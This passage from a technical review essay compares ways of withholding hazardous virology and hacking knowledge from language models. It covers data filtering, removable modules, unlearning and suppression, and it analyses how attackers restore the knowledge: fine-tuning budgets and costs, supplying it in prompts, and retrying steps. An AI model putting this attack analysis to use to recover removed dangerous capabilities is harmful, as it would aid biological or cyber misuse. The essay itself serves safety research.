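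The attack was also very small, using only 200 passages of cybersecurity text. If the relearning test cut passages to 128 tokens, as the unlearning stage did, the attacker had at most 26,000 tokens of unique text. GRAM's attacker had about 20 times as many per domain, and SGTM's needed about 3,600 times as many biology tokens. Ronchetti acknowledges the narrow margin and the short attack, and did not compare the method with RMU.

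| Method | Model size | Attacker's data | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 254 million | Biology articles, mixed equally with others, until full recovery | Biology tokens needed to match the baseline | 92 million (strict filter 92, weak filter 85, RMU 13) |
| GRAM, children's stories | 26 million | About 33,000 tokens per deleted topic | Compute ratio on deleted topics | 0.77 → 0.86 (filtering 0.78 → 0.87, MaxEnt 0.84 → 0.98) |
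| GRAM, papers and code | 800 million | About 0.5 million tokens per deleted domain | Compute ratio on deleted domains | Close to filtering; most of MaxEnt's removal reversed |
| REX, public version | 26 billion (Gemma 4), 35 billion (Qwen3.5), and Intern-S2 | 250 million tokens of general instructions without life sciences | WMDP biology accuracy | 30–34% → 56–65% |
| Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning | 4 billion | 200 cybersecurity passages | WMDP cybersecurity accuracy | No recovery from 48% (original model 49%) |

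The rows can't be used to rank the methods by tamper resistance, because their measures differ and their budgets differ widely. The comparisons with filtering are the most informative, but they are available only for SGTM and GRAM.

### Attacks these studies did not try

Only the SGTM experiment continued fine-tuning until the model had fully recovered the knowledge, and that model was thousands of times smaller than the largest open-weight ones. The experiment also tested only SGTM's default settings, not the looser ones a developer would need to serve trusted users. Fine-tuning attacks on the larger GRAM models have used at most half a million tokens per domain.

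A real attacker would also try many ways of fine-tuning and keep the one that worked best. None of the four papers describes such a search, although Roland and colleagues took the best point of each run. The reported amounts of fine-tuning are for one procedure, and a better one might need less.

Reinforcement learning is also missing. An attacker could have a model practise tasks instead of training it on text. This matters most for hacking, where a program can check automatically whether an exploit works and where GLM-5.3 gained part of its skill through practice. Virology has no comparably easy check. Practice might restore a skill if fragments of it remain in the core, and prediction loss on research papers might not reveal those fragments beforehand.

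These studies do not measure dangerous capability directly. SGTM and GRAM have results only for prediction loss, and the results for the other two methods come from multiple-choice questions, which are a proxy. No one in these studies asked a fine-tuned model to plan an experiment or to find and exploit a flaw in a program.

A larger version of the relearning test would fill part of this gap without using hazardous material. Roland and colleagues have trained a GRAM model and a filtered model, each with 5 billion parameters and with cybersecurity removed. Fine-tuning both on increasing amounts of the missing papers, from the current 0.2% to the full 250 million tokens, would show whether GRAM still resists relearning as well as filtering does when the attacker has as much text as the developer had.

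## How long a model that never saw the data resists fine-tuning

In tests so far, the public versions of SGTM and GRAM resisted fine-tuning about as long as filtered models did. If that remains true of larger models, deleting a module protects roughly as well as filtering the data. Researchers have attacked filtered language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters by fine-tuning them on hundreds of millions of tokens, far more than anyone has used on a large modular model. Their results indicate how well deletion could work if it left none of the targeted knowledge in the model.

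If a little fine-tuning is enough to teach virology to a model trained without virology data, the same attack should work on a core whose virology module has been removed. If the filtered model resists the attack, that is weaker evidence that the core will too, because virology knowledge that leaked into the core during training might let it relearn the subject with less fine-tuning.

Comparing the two models also requires the filter and the module's labels to cover the same text, and the core to learn as well as the filtered model. Treating filtering as the best possible result also assumes that no method makes a subject harder to teach a network than leaving it out of the training data. A method from November 2026 casts doubt on that assumption.

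### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep language models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They had a language model extract 6,178 specialist terms, such as "filoviruses" and "viral assembly", from 15,231 papers. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept. A small classifier decided which of the remaining documents to drop. Building and running this filter took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

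The word list alone caught 98% of the target documents in a test collection that included ordinary web pages, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. The team preferred removing too much to removing too little, so its strong filter dropped everything the list flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.4% in a short final phase. The weak filter added the classifier in the final phase and dropped 5% of documents there.

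O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering. They tested the models on two versions of the WMDP biology questions, because they had found that a model could score 46% on the original by always choosing the longest answer. One version kept only the 868 questions that three other models couldn't guess from the answers alone. The other hid the list of options and scored the probability of each answer separately.

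| Model | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, options hidden | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

With the answer options hidden, the filtered models scored at about chance, but on multiple choice they kept at least half of their above-chance accuracy. Anthropic found a similar result when it filtered out text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, measured relative to chance. So a filtered model may still know something about the subject, or at least guess well.

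O'Brien's team attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 papers that included the sources of the test questions. The attack made two passes over the papers, totaling 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted it more than ten times as long as models protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. The measured resistance depends partly on the length of the test, because the attack stopped at the end of the second pass.

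In a second test, fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't change the filtered models' biology scores. Harmless training had restored much of the biology knowledge in REX's public versions, but the filtered models had little of that knowledge to restore.

Some attacks on the filtered models worked, at least partly. One searched for small changes to the model's internal vectors that made it answer 32 sample questions correctly. It worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but failed when the options were hidden, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it taught the model general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Another attack combined fine-tuning with a prompt containing the relevant passage, and it defeated all of their defences.

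They concede that 305 million tokens is "not a very large amount". It is about 0.06% of the tokens used to pretrain the models, and someone equipped to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run 10,000. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one such run at about $50, provided the attacker already has suitable text.

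O'Brien and colleagues expect an attacker's main obstacle to be getting the training text, because WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make. But that sum also covered test questions and fields other than biology, and the biology papers came from PubMed, a public database. Truly hazardous material would be harder to assemble, but nobody has measured how much harder, or how much of that material an attacker would need.

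### Filtering word by word

O'Brien's team kept or dropped whole documents. In web text, this discards a lot of harmless material and still lets some of the subject through. Rathi and Radford (2026) found this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, when they tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. But about 77% of all documents contained some medical tokens.

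They therefore trained a classifier to label individual tokens and tried two ways of using the labels. In loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but never learns to predict them. Removal also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model can't use them as context either. Loss masking closely resembles the training a gradient-routed core would get if its labels applied to single tokens.

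The researchers trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and asked how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. This slowdown is the compute ratio turned upside down:

compute slowdown = 1 / compute ratio

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for token removal, or compute ratios of about 0.03 and 0.00014. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams.

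The 7,000-fold slowdown looks like an extrapolation, because it would match an unfiltered model much smaller than any in the main series. The amount of training text grew in proportion to model size, so training compute grew roughly with the square of model size, and the largest model used only about (1,816 / 61)² ≈ 890 times as much compute as the smallest. The ratio of 0.03 for document filtering is more reliable, and it is far below the 0.42 that filtering reached in GRAM's 5-billion-parameter experiment. A likely reason is that Rathi and Radford filtered the subject out of the whole web collection, whereas GRAM's filter removed only a set of papers.

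Next they fine-tuned the models on PubMed articles until the models' loss on them matched the unfiltered model's, using the learning rate that reached that loss fastest. At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering required 1.5 times as many tokens as RMU, loss masking 3 times as many, and removal 13 times as many.

Removal resisted fine-tuning almost nine times as long as document filtering. "A model that never saw the data" is therefore a loose description, and the baseline for modular training depends on the quality of the filter. SGTM and GRAM routed whole articles or batches, and have only been shown to match filters of the same kind. Routing by token might bring some of the same gain. The early virology test by Cloud and colleagues did route single tokens, but only 20 of them.

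Rathi and Radford also tested flawed filtering. Filtering that started 40% of the way through training was about ten times less effective than filtering from the start. Random label errors also made filtering much less effective, and the first few percentage points of error did the most harm. A stricter threshold could make up for a poor classifier, but it would discard more useful text and require more training to compensate. Absorption should give modular methods an advantage over filtering when labels are unreliable, though Rathi and Radford did not compare the two.

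### Viral proteins

In October 2026, researchers at AISI, the University of Oxford and elsewhere turned to protein language models, which read sequences of amino acids instead of words. During training, the model sees a protein with some positions hidden and predicts the amino acid at each hidden position. Biologists use such models for tasks such as estimating how a mutation will affect a protein. Because someone designing a dangerous virus could use them too, several developers have left viral sequences out of the training data.

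Other researchers had fine-tuned Evo 2, a genome model trained without viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and restored some of the missing ability. But there was no unfiltered Evo 2 to show how much was missing, so it was hard to tell how well filtering the data had worked. Maiwald and colleagues therefore trained both filtered and unfiltered models. They used the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and trained each model on about 315 billion tokens.

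The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the sequences. The narrowest removed proteins from families of viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11%. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their loss on other proteins almost unchanged. The effect grew with model size. When the unfiltered model grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, it got much better at ranking the effects of viral mutations, while a model trained without viral proteins made 36% of that gain. On non-viral proteins, the filtered models made 99% of the unfiltered model's gain.

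Filtering can only remove an ability that training on the data would have produced, and its effect varied across virus families. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about three quarters of the lost ability to predict viral sequences, apparently because the unfiltered model was best at them. Filtering barely changed the ranking of mutations for the influenza family.

Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored performance at every model size. The largest model took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, to match the unfiltered model's predictions of viral sequences. The team puts the cost at $47 to $79. Recovering the ability to rank mutations took about a third as long. The retrained models became slightly worse on non-viral proteins.

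Maiwald and colleagues note that larger models took more compute to restore, and that this could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. Their figures give limited support for that projection. The 3-billion-parameter model took between 3 and 6 times as much compute to restore as the 650-million-parameter model, but it also uses 4.1 times as much compute per token. The number of tokens needed may not have risen between these two sizes, although it clearly rose between the smaller ones. Developers also need more compute to train larger models, so an increase in the compute an attacker needs doesn't mean the attack is becoming harder relative to training the model.

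Several differences from language models made recovery easy here. The missing data was public, clean and already sorted by species, so an attacker would have almost no collecting to do. The team therefore left the cost of collecting data out of its estimate, but O'Brien and colleagues were counting on that cost to protect language models. Protein models are also small, so a modest budget pays for a lot of training. But the sorting also made the filter unusually good, because a database entry states which organism a protein comes from, whereas a web page may mention virology in passing. The effect of filtering did not last even though the labels were far better than a language model's developer could hope for.

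The missing viral data is also biologically related to the data that remained. When the team fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only, its score on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model. This complicates the use of unrelated data to test for hidden knowledge, because part of the ability returned in a model that had never seen a viral protein. Practice in ranking mutations presumably carries over from one kind of protein to another. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* similarly reports that filtered biological models may already contain dual-use signals, which a simple linear classifier can read out.

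Nobody yet knows how far these results apply to other designs. Maiwald's team trained each model only once and for fewer steps than the original ESM-2. The team also measured the models' skill with viral proteins, and no accepted test shows how dangerous a given level of that skill is.

### DETER: suppression during pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether training a model on false information would make it harder to fine-tune than a model that had never seen the data. They rewrote their biology papers to make the contents false and added them to the final phase of training. This barely slowed later attacks and often raised the models' scores on the biology questions, perhaps because the false papers still taught them the vocabulary.

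Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success with a simpler idea. They removed the most medical documents from a collection of educational web pages, amounting to 20% of its tokens, and trained on the remainder. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on the most strongly medical of the removed documents. Leaving out details of the optimiser, that step is

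new weights = old weights + c · η × gradient of the medical loss

where c, the strength of the suppression, was usually 5. The plus sign makes the model worse at medical text, and the ordinary steps in between repair the damage to everything else.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model on PubMed articles until it reached the unfiltered model's loss. The table shows how many million tokens this took. They had applied RMU to the document-filtered model, so the RMU result also reflects filtering.

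| Parameters | Document filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER | DETER ÷ document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 | 13.5 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 | 20.4 |

In the largest model, loss on general text was only 0.01 higher than without filtering. The increase was larger for biology, though smaller than under token filtering. The table also shows that, with document filtering, larger models needed slightly fewer tokens to catch up, so size alone didn't protect them. The GRAM experiments had left that question open.

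The small invented network from the previous section, whose score was the product of two weights, illustrates how suppression could make a model resist fine-tuning for longer than if it had never seen the data. Without any virology training, both weights are at 0.1. If suppression shrinks both to 0.01, the loss is still 0.69, but fine-tuning needs about 65% more steps to reduce it to 0.13, because the gradient on each weight is proportional to the other weight. Random weights are a fairly good starting point for learning, and training can move a network to a worse one. It is unknown whether anything like this happens in DETER, and Glarou and Jaggi leave the mechanism to future work.

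In the DETER experiments, too, a high loss before the attack did not guarantee resistance. DETER keeps separate optimiser averages for suppression and ordinary training, as SGTM and GRAM do for their modules. When the smallest model used one set of averages for both, its medical loss before the attack rose by 11 instead of 0.5, but it took no longer to retrain. Its loss on biology also rose by more than 25.

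At 521 million parameters, suppression from the start of training raised the number of tokens needed for fine-tuning to 13.5 times that for filtering. Starting suppression 60% of the way through training raised it to 16 times, but did slightly more harm to biology and general knowledge.

DETER's advantage is smaller when measured by performance on medical questions. Glarou and Jaggi tracked this while continuing the attack on their two largest models well past the point where PubMed loss had recovered. At the end, DETER's models were still worse at the questions than the document-filtered ones, but the token-filtered models had become just as hard to improve. And 2.09 million tokens is so little text that a single H100 would process it in less than a minute at the protein study's estimate of chip speed.

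### Why the measured costs differ so widely

| Model | Attacker's text | Share of pretraining tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, filtered, 6.9 billion parameters | 305 million tokens | 0.06% | The team still counts the model as resistant |
| Maiwald and colleagues, filtered, 3 billion | About 0.8 to 1.3 billion | 0.25% to 0.4% | Matches the unfiltered model on viral proteins |
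| Glarou and Jaggi, filtered, 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.0005% | Matches the unfiltered model on PubMed |
| Glarou and Jaggi, DETER, 1.03 billion | 2.09 million | 0.01% | Matches the unfiltered model on PubMed |

The amount of text attackers used on the filtered models in this table varies ten-thousandfold, and much of that variation comes from how each team defined success. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model learned medicine from educational web pages, so it had seen few research articles. A filtered model trained directly on PubMed learns the style and vocabulary of research articles along with the medicine, so it can match the unfiltered model's loss on them with less medical knowledge. The same can happen in Rathi and Radford's test. In the SGTM experiment, by contrast, the baseline had trained on the same kind of Wikipedia article used in the test, and a filtered model a quarter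 of the size needed 92 million biology tokens to catch up.

O'Brien's team measured accuracy on exam questions, which may improve only after training on a lot of text. The protein models had to match a model trained on the full set of viral sequences.

No single number measures how long a model that never saw the data resists fine-tuning. Comparisons within a study are still meaningful, because every model is fine-tuned on the same text and measured against the same endpoint. SGTM resisted for as long as strict filtering did, which is good evidence that it removed the knowledge thoroughly from that model. That result can't be used to estimate the cost of attacking a larger model, and the reported costs for filtered models are below $100.

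### Combining suppression with modules

If DETER's result holds up, a core with its module deleted could in principle become harder to teach than a filtered model. DETER already provides much of the method, since it uses labelled target-domain text to change a model without letting the model learn from it. A developer could train the module on virology papers as usual, but occasionally switch it off and take a suppression step on the core. Glarou and Jaggi did not try this combination and mention SGTM only as a method for future comparison.

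Suppression could interfere with absorption. In the invented network with a core c and a module m, an unlabelled virology sentence raised c by only 0.018η once m had reached 4. If suppression has pushed c down to −2, the total score is 2 instead of 4, so the network makes larger errors and the same sentence raises c by 0.12η, more than six times as much. The module could make up the difference by growing to 6, but SGTM's modules were already too small to serve trusted users well. The conflict would be more direct in GRAM, because in the larger experiments its core also learns from half of the labelled target-domain batches.

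DETER's good results with a late start suggest a way around this. A developer could train the modular model normally for the first 60% of pretraining, then copy it. The original would continue training with its modules and go to trusted users. The copy would lose its modules and finish training with suppression, for public release. Training both would take up to 40% more compute than a single pretraining run, and the experiment would have to show that suppression still works on a core that had previously trained with a module.

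Adding the module afterwards, as an adapter on a suppressed core, would cost the developer less, but the module would then have to overcome the resistance meant for attackers. A delay of 2 million tokens would hardly matter to a developer with 250 million tokens of virology to train on, the amount available in GRAM's largest experiment, or to an attacker with the same papers.

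## Knowledge that overlaps with useful skills or is supplied at run time

Attackers may not always need to train the missing subject back into the model, as those considered so far had to. The core can keep part of a dangerous ability because harmless work requires the same knowledge, and a user can supply missing knowledge while the model runs.

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) uses animals to illustrate entanglement, the overlap between dangerous and useful knowledge. In its example, a cat is anything with ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. A developer can delete the definition of a tiger from a model, but must keep "big" and "striped" for the model to still understand zebras. Anyone can then restore the deleted concept by describing a big, striped cat to the model.

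The more a dangerous subject overlaps with other subjects, the less of it a developer can delete and the less an attacker has to restore. The amount of overlap varies a lot between fields.

### Rare specialist facts

Facts that appear in few documents and support little else are the easiest to remove. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on scientific knowledge because it is precise and comes from a small part of the training data. They contrast it with toxicity, which a model can produce without knowing any particular fact. Other researchers who filtered toxic text out of pretraining data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack.

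Lisp is the closest case in the modular experiments, and deleting GRAM's module removed far more there than in any other domain. The loss affects only people who write Lisp, and file types made the labels almost perfect.

Labels are less reliable when a subject appears only briefly in a document. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early language model that learned basic French from occasional French sentences in its English training documents. A filter that labels whole documents by language would have let those sentences through. They also warn that some text improves an ability without containing any of the knowledge a classifier looks for.

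### Vaccines and pathogens

Virology has its own journals and vocabulary, so a developer can label much of it, but labeling only the dangerous part is far harder. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that vaccine developers need the same virology that could help someone make a pathogen. O'Brien and colleagues used the WMDP questions as their target instead of deciding for themselves which knowledge is dangerous.

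Removing a wider area of knowledge also weakens related subjects. Both SGTM and REX left the public model markedly weaker in subjects close to their biology targets. Finer labels reduce this damage. Rathi and Radford tried to remove medicine but keep biology by training models with 3% to 50% of all tokens filtered out. For the same loss on medical text, filtering individual tokens harmed biology less than filtering whole documents. In their largest models, token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and left scores in other subjects unchanged. Their classifier reads the words on both sides of a token because a word like "virus" can be about medicine or computer security.

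Still, the models lost medical knowledge, including what ordinary people use. When another language model graded answers to common health questions, it was about ten times less likely to rate the token-filtered models' answers correct than the unfiltered model's. One answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Medicine was a stand-in for more dangerous knowledge, but a developer who withheld all of virology would likewise lose useful knowledge along with the dangerous parts.

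The developer also cannot easily restore a finer boundary afterwards. The filtered models could distinguish medical text from other text almost as well as an unfiltered model, but had difficulty distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. They could therefore be trained to refuse medical questions in general, but training them to refuse questions about only some branches of medicine would be much harder.

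Modular training doesn't separate the vaccine knowledge from the pathogen knowledge either. Both go into the virology module, and the developer decides who gets it. This works well for a vetted vaccine laboratory but doesn't help a student or a small clinic that relies on the public model. Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation may be impossible by any method when the overlap is large.

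### Hacking

Offensive hacking is the hardest of the three cases because much of it is programming. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read code, work out what happens on unexpected input and write a program that produces that input. Programmers need the same abilities to debug their own software, and a security patch shows both the flaw and its repair. A model's developer could label security papers, published exploits and practice exercises, but not the general programming skill that hacking requires.

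How much of the ability those labels would remove depends on where it comes from, and accounts differ. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic didn't train that model on security tasks, and its security skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. The blog post *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) suggests instead that most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning on cyberattacks, but presents this as a guess about training that outsiders can't see.

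Both explanations seem to apply to GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a company that set out to build a better coding agent and also got a model very good at finding exploits, though the company had deliberately added relevant data and exercises. A developer could try to route the exercises into a module if practice matters most, but there may be no separate body of data to route if general coding matters most.

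The GRAM experiment doesn't settle this. Its cybersecurity module was trained on research papers, while ordinary code was used to train the core. Deleting the module therefore preserved programming ability, which is good for legitimate users, but also any hacking ability that comes from it. REX removed more, but it also greatly weakened ordinary computer science ability. A convincing result would show that the model became much worse at building exploits but only slightly worse at writing and repairing software. Neither experiment measured these abilities.

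### Putting the knowledge in the prompt

Even a perfect deletion leaves the model able to read. Language models can use facts and follow instructions that appear only in the prompt, an ability known as in-context learning. Shumailov and colleagues argue that this undermines removal as a way to control what a model does. If M is the original model, M′ the model after removal and X a forbidden task, an attacker looks for a prompt such that

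M′(prompt + X) ≈ M(X)

In their example, a developer removes every use of the word "bomb" from the training data but keeps ordinary chemistry. The attacker describes the object without naming it, and the model infers the rest. Retraining from scratch without the data wouldn't help, because the model can answer without the word. They conclude that developers must also filter a model's inputs and outputs, but expect these filters to be imperfect too.

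O'Brien and colleagues tested a simple version of this attack on their filtered models. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts of biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The model received only the question in the closed-book test, and both the question and the abstract in the open-book test. The filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well on the open-book test.

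Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models gave better protection. These models failed to answer correctly even when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. They were also more resistant to prompts with 16 worked examples and to small changes to their internal vectors. But no combination withstood fine-tuning followed by an open-book test. A likely reason is that fine-tuning undoes the circuit breaking, which leaves a filtered model that can find the answer in the passage.

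The open-book result is easy to overrate because the questions were designed so that a non-expert with the abstract could answer them without any model. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about search tools. Someone who can give a model a search engine can also use the engine directly, so the model may add little. This argument is persuasive for looking up a fact, but less so for a task that involves finding, understanding and combining hundreds of papers. A model could save a novice a great deal of work on such a task, and the test didn't include any.

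An attacker who wants to supply missing knowledge at run time must also have that knowledge. Rare facts are the easiest knowledge to delete, but they are also the easiest to supply if the attacker can find them, because each fits in a sentence. A whole field is harder to supply. Nobody has published a test of SGTM or GRAM in which the missing information is supplied at run time, but Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be as vulnerable to this attack as filtering is.

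A model's ability to use supplied knowledge can be an advantage in a closed service. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could run one filtered model for everybody and connect it to a library of sensitive documents only for trusted users. This would give a vaccine laboratory some of the benefits of a virology module without special pretraining.

### Working it out again

A stronger objection is that a sufficiently capable model won't need the attacker to supply the missing knowledge. It might re-derive it from the knowledge it retains, or acquire it through continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from what it reads and does after its release. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that large models may recover a dangerous capability by combining harmless facts that the developer left in place.

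How far this goes should depend on the subject. Reasoning alone cannot reveal an arbitrary fact, such as the result of an experiment that could have come out several ways. Someone has to look it up or repeat the experiment. A program, by contrast, contains everything needed to find its flaws, and a model can run the code to check its guesses. Biology falls somewhere between the two. In the protein study, training on non-viral proteins restored much of the model's ability to rank viral mutations, although this relied on new training data as well as what the model already knew.

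In the comments on the GRAM forum post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, a reader asked whether the method would still be useful once models could learn continually and re-derive missing knowledge. The reply was that it would, and that the same question applies to data filtering. The main example was an attacker who puts huge amounts of virology in an advanced model's prompt. The attacker would have to pay for the model to process perhaps millions of tokens, which a model that already knew virology wouldn't need. The developer of a closed model could also monitor the prompt and step in before the model produced dangerous instructions.

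The second half of this reply fails for open weights, because the developer never sees the inputs or outputs of a copy on someone else's computer. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend controlling the training data of open-weight models, but consider monitoring and filtering a running system the best protection against recombined knowledge. Users of an open-weight model can switch off the monitoring and filtering.

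The first half still holds, but less strongly than for a closed service. Someone with the weights can either put the papers in a prompt or fine-tune the model on them once, so the extra effort is at most that of the easier option. Continual learning could make even fine-tuning unnecessary, because the model would retain what it read in normal use.

Siddiqui and colleagues argue that removal is worthwhile even if it won't stop every attacker, because most attackers have limited resources and removal makes their work harder. This argument is reasonable for today's models, but it would be weaker for a model that could find papers, read them and plan from them, because that model would do much of the attacker's work itself. The models in the SGTM and GRAM experiments were far too small to show how a highly capable model would behave.

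### Predicting text, recalling facts and carrying out a task

The practical importance of these results depends on what a model can help someone do, but the modular studies mostly measured test loss and factual recall. Test loss shows how well a model predicts text about a subject, and factual recall is its ability to answer questions about that subject. Carrying out a harmful task requires completing a chain of steps, often with tools, and correcting mistakes along the way.

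The SGTM and GRAM studies measured only loss, the REX study measured recall of dangerous subjects, and the tests of key-locked models covered loss, invented biographies and ordinary instructions. None measured performance on a harmful task. O'Brien and colleagues note the same limitation in their biology questions, since real misuse might also require the model to use tools or interpret images.

Results on one measure don't always carry over to another. Rathi and Radford's document-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams, yet the quality of its written answers to health questions declined much less than that of the token-filtered models. They also note that loss overstates the effect of methods such as loss masking, which stop a model from learning to predict the very tokens used to test it. The same caution applies to SGTM and GRAM, because gradient routing also acts directly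 on how a model learns to predict labelled text.

Tests of hacking have moved furthest toward real tasks. AISI began by asking models questions in a chat, then used capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system to find hidden text, and now simulates multi-step attacks. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain that Anthropic was most worried by Claude Mythos Preview's ability to turn separate flaws into a complete attack.

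Even within hacking, success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next. Axios reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding known vulnerabilities, beating Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both at developing exploits. In 41 exploit tasks, Kimi K3, another open-weight model, never managed to run code of its choice on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 of the tasks on average.

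A short calculation shows why a modest loss of knowledge can matter a great deal or hardly at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. The complete model gets each step right 95% of the time, and the public version, without its module, 80%:

complete model: 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

public version: 0.80²⁰ ≈ 0.01

Deletion makes success about 30 times less likely. If the attacker can check each step and try it up to three times, with independent chances of success, the public version gets through a step with probability 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992, and through all 20 with probability 0.992²⁰ ≈ 0.85. The complete model's chance rises to nearly 1, so retries remove most of the protection.

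Hacking often allows this kind of checking, because a computer can run an attempted exploit and immediately show whether it worked. In biology, a failed step may waste days of laboratory work and leave a novice unsure what went wrong. The same drop in knowledge could therefore protect much better against misuse of virology than against hacking.

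## Costs, alternatives and use in actual releases

The choice between modules and data filtering depends mainly on how many versions of the model a developer needs and how well it can label the text.

### One public model

A developer that wants only a public model has no use for the dangerous knowledge, so it can filter that knowledge out of the training data and pretrain once. O'Brien and colleagues used less than 1% of the training compute to build and run their filter.

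Like filtering, modular training produces one public model, but that model is slightly worse on general text. In GRAM's main test, its compute ratio on general text was 0.96, against 0.99 for filtering, so matching filtering would take roughly 3% more training (0.99 / 0.96 ≈ 1.03).

Modules have an advantage over filtering when labels are poor, because absorption catches some of the text that a classifier misses. But the developer could use the same 3% of compute for a better classifier, which is at least three times what O'Brien's whole filter used. I would try that first, and turn to modules only if the remaining errors were ones that no practical classifier could find.

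Modules can also spare a developer from retraining after a filtering mistake. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer may discover such a mistake only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again. If the filter removed too much, a developer who used modules can keep the relevant module in the model. If it removed too little, modules help only to the extent that they absorbed what the filter missed.

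### A public model and one trusted version

If the developer also wants a full version for vetted users, training a second model on unfiltered data doubles the pretraining cost. Anthropic calls this cost prohibitive for frontier models and presents GRAM as a way to avoid it.

A developer can get two versions with less compute by pretraining once on filtered data, publishing the result, and fine-tuning a private copy on the withheld text. In GRAM's experiment with research papers and code, each target domain made up 0.25% of the training tokens, so three passes over one domain would take less than 1% of the compute of a pretraining run. The developer then has two models to serve, or one model and an adapter. The adapters in that experiment did about as well as GRAM when only one was switched on.

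Some developers don't need a full version of their open model because they can give trusted users monitored access to a more capable closed model. OpenAI, for example, already had such a model, o3, when it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In such cases, a full version of the open model matters mainly to users who must run it privately, such as a laboratory with confidential data.

### Many versions

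With four restricted domains there are 16 capability profiles, and filtering would take 16 pretraining runs. Fine-tuning is again much cheaper. Each domain is switched on in eight of the profiles, so a developer that fine-tunes a separate copy for every profile has to teach a domain 4 × 8 = 32 times. With three passes each time, the total is

32 × 3 × 0.25% = 24% of a pretraining run

Compute alone therefore doesn't rule out making a separate model for each of the 16 profiles, but each complete model takes up memory on the developer's servers even when few customers are using it. Adapters avoid the need for full copies, but they worked poorly together in GRAM's tests. A modular model could serve all 16 profiles from one set of weights by switching modules on or off for each request.

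| Release plan | Separate filtered runs | One filtered run, then fine-tuning | One modular run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model only | 1 run, 1 model | No fine-tuning needed | 1 run, 1 model |
| Public model and one trusted version | 2 runs, 2 models | 1 run and 1 fine-tune; 2 models, or 1 with an adapter | 1 run, 1 model with a removable module |
| Every combination of four domains | 16 runs, 16 models | 1 run and 15 fine-tunes, 16 models; or 1 with 4 adapters | 1 run, 1 model with 4 removable modules |

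Few developers would need all 16 combinations. Most customers would probably want access to none of the restricted subjects, one of them or all of them, which makes six profiles. Maintaining six separate models would still be a nuisance, especially if the developer updates them every few months.

A company has the best reason to train modules when it serves many kinds of vetted customers and its labels are unreliable. But nobody has tested these two conditions together, since GRAM's experiment with missing labels measured only the core.

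### Training after pretraining

These counts leave out instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, which now take a good deal of compute. The Chinese company Moonshot AI describes its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on its website as a version of Kimi K3 that was trained further, with reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of tasks.

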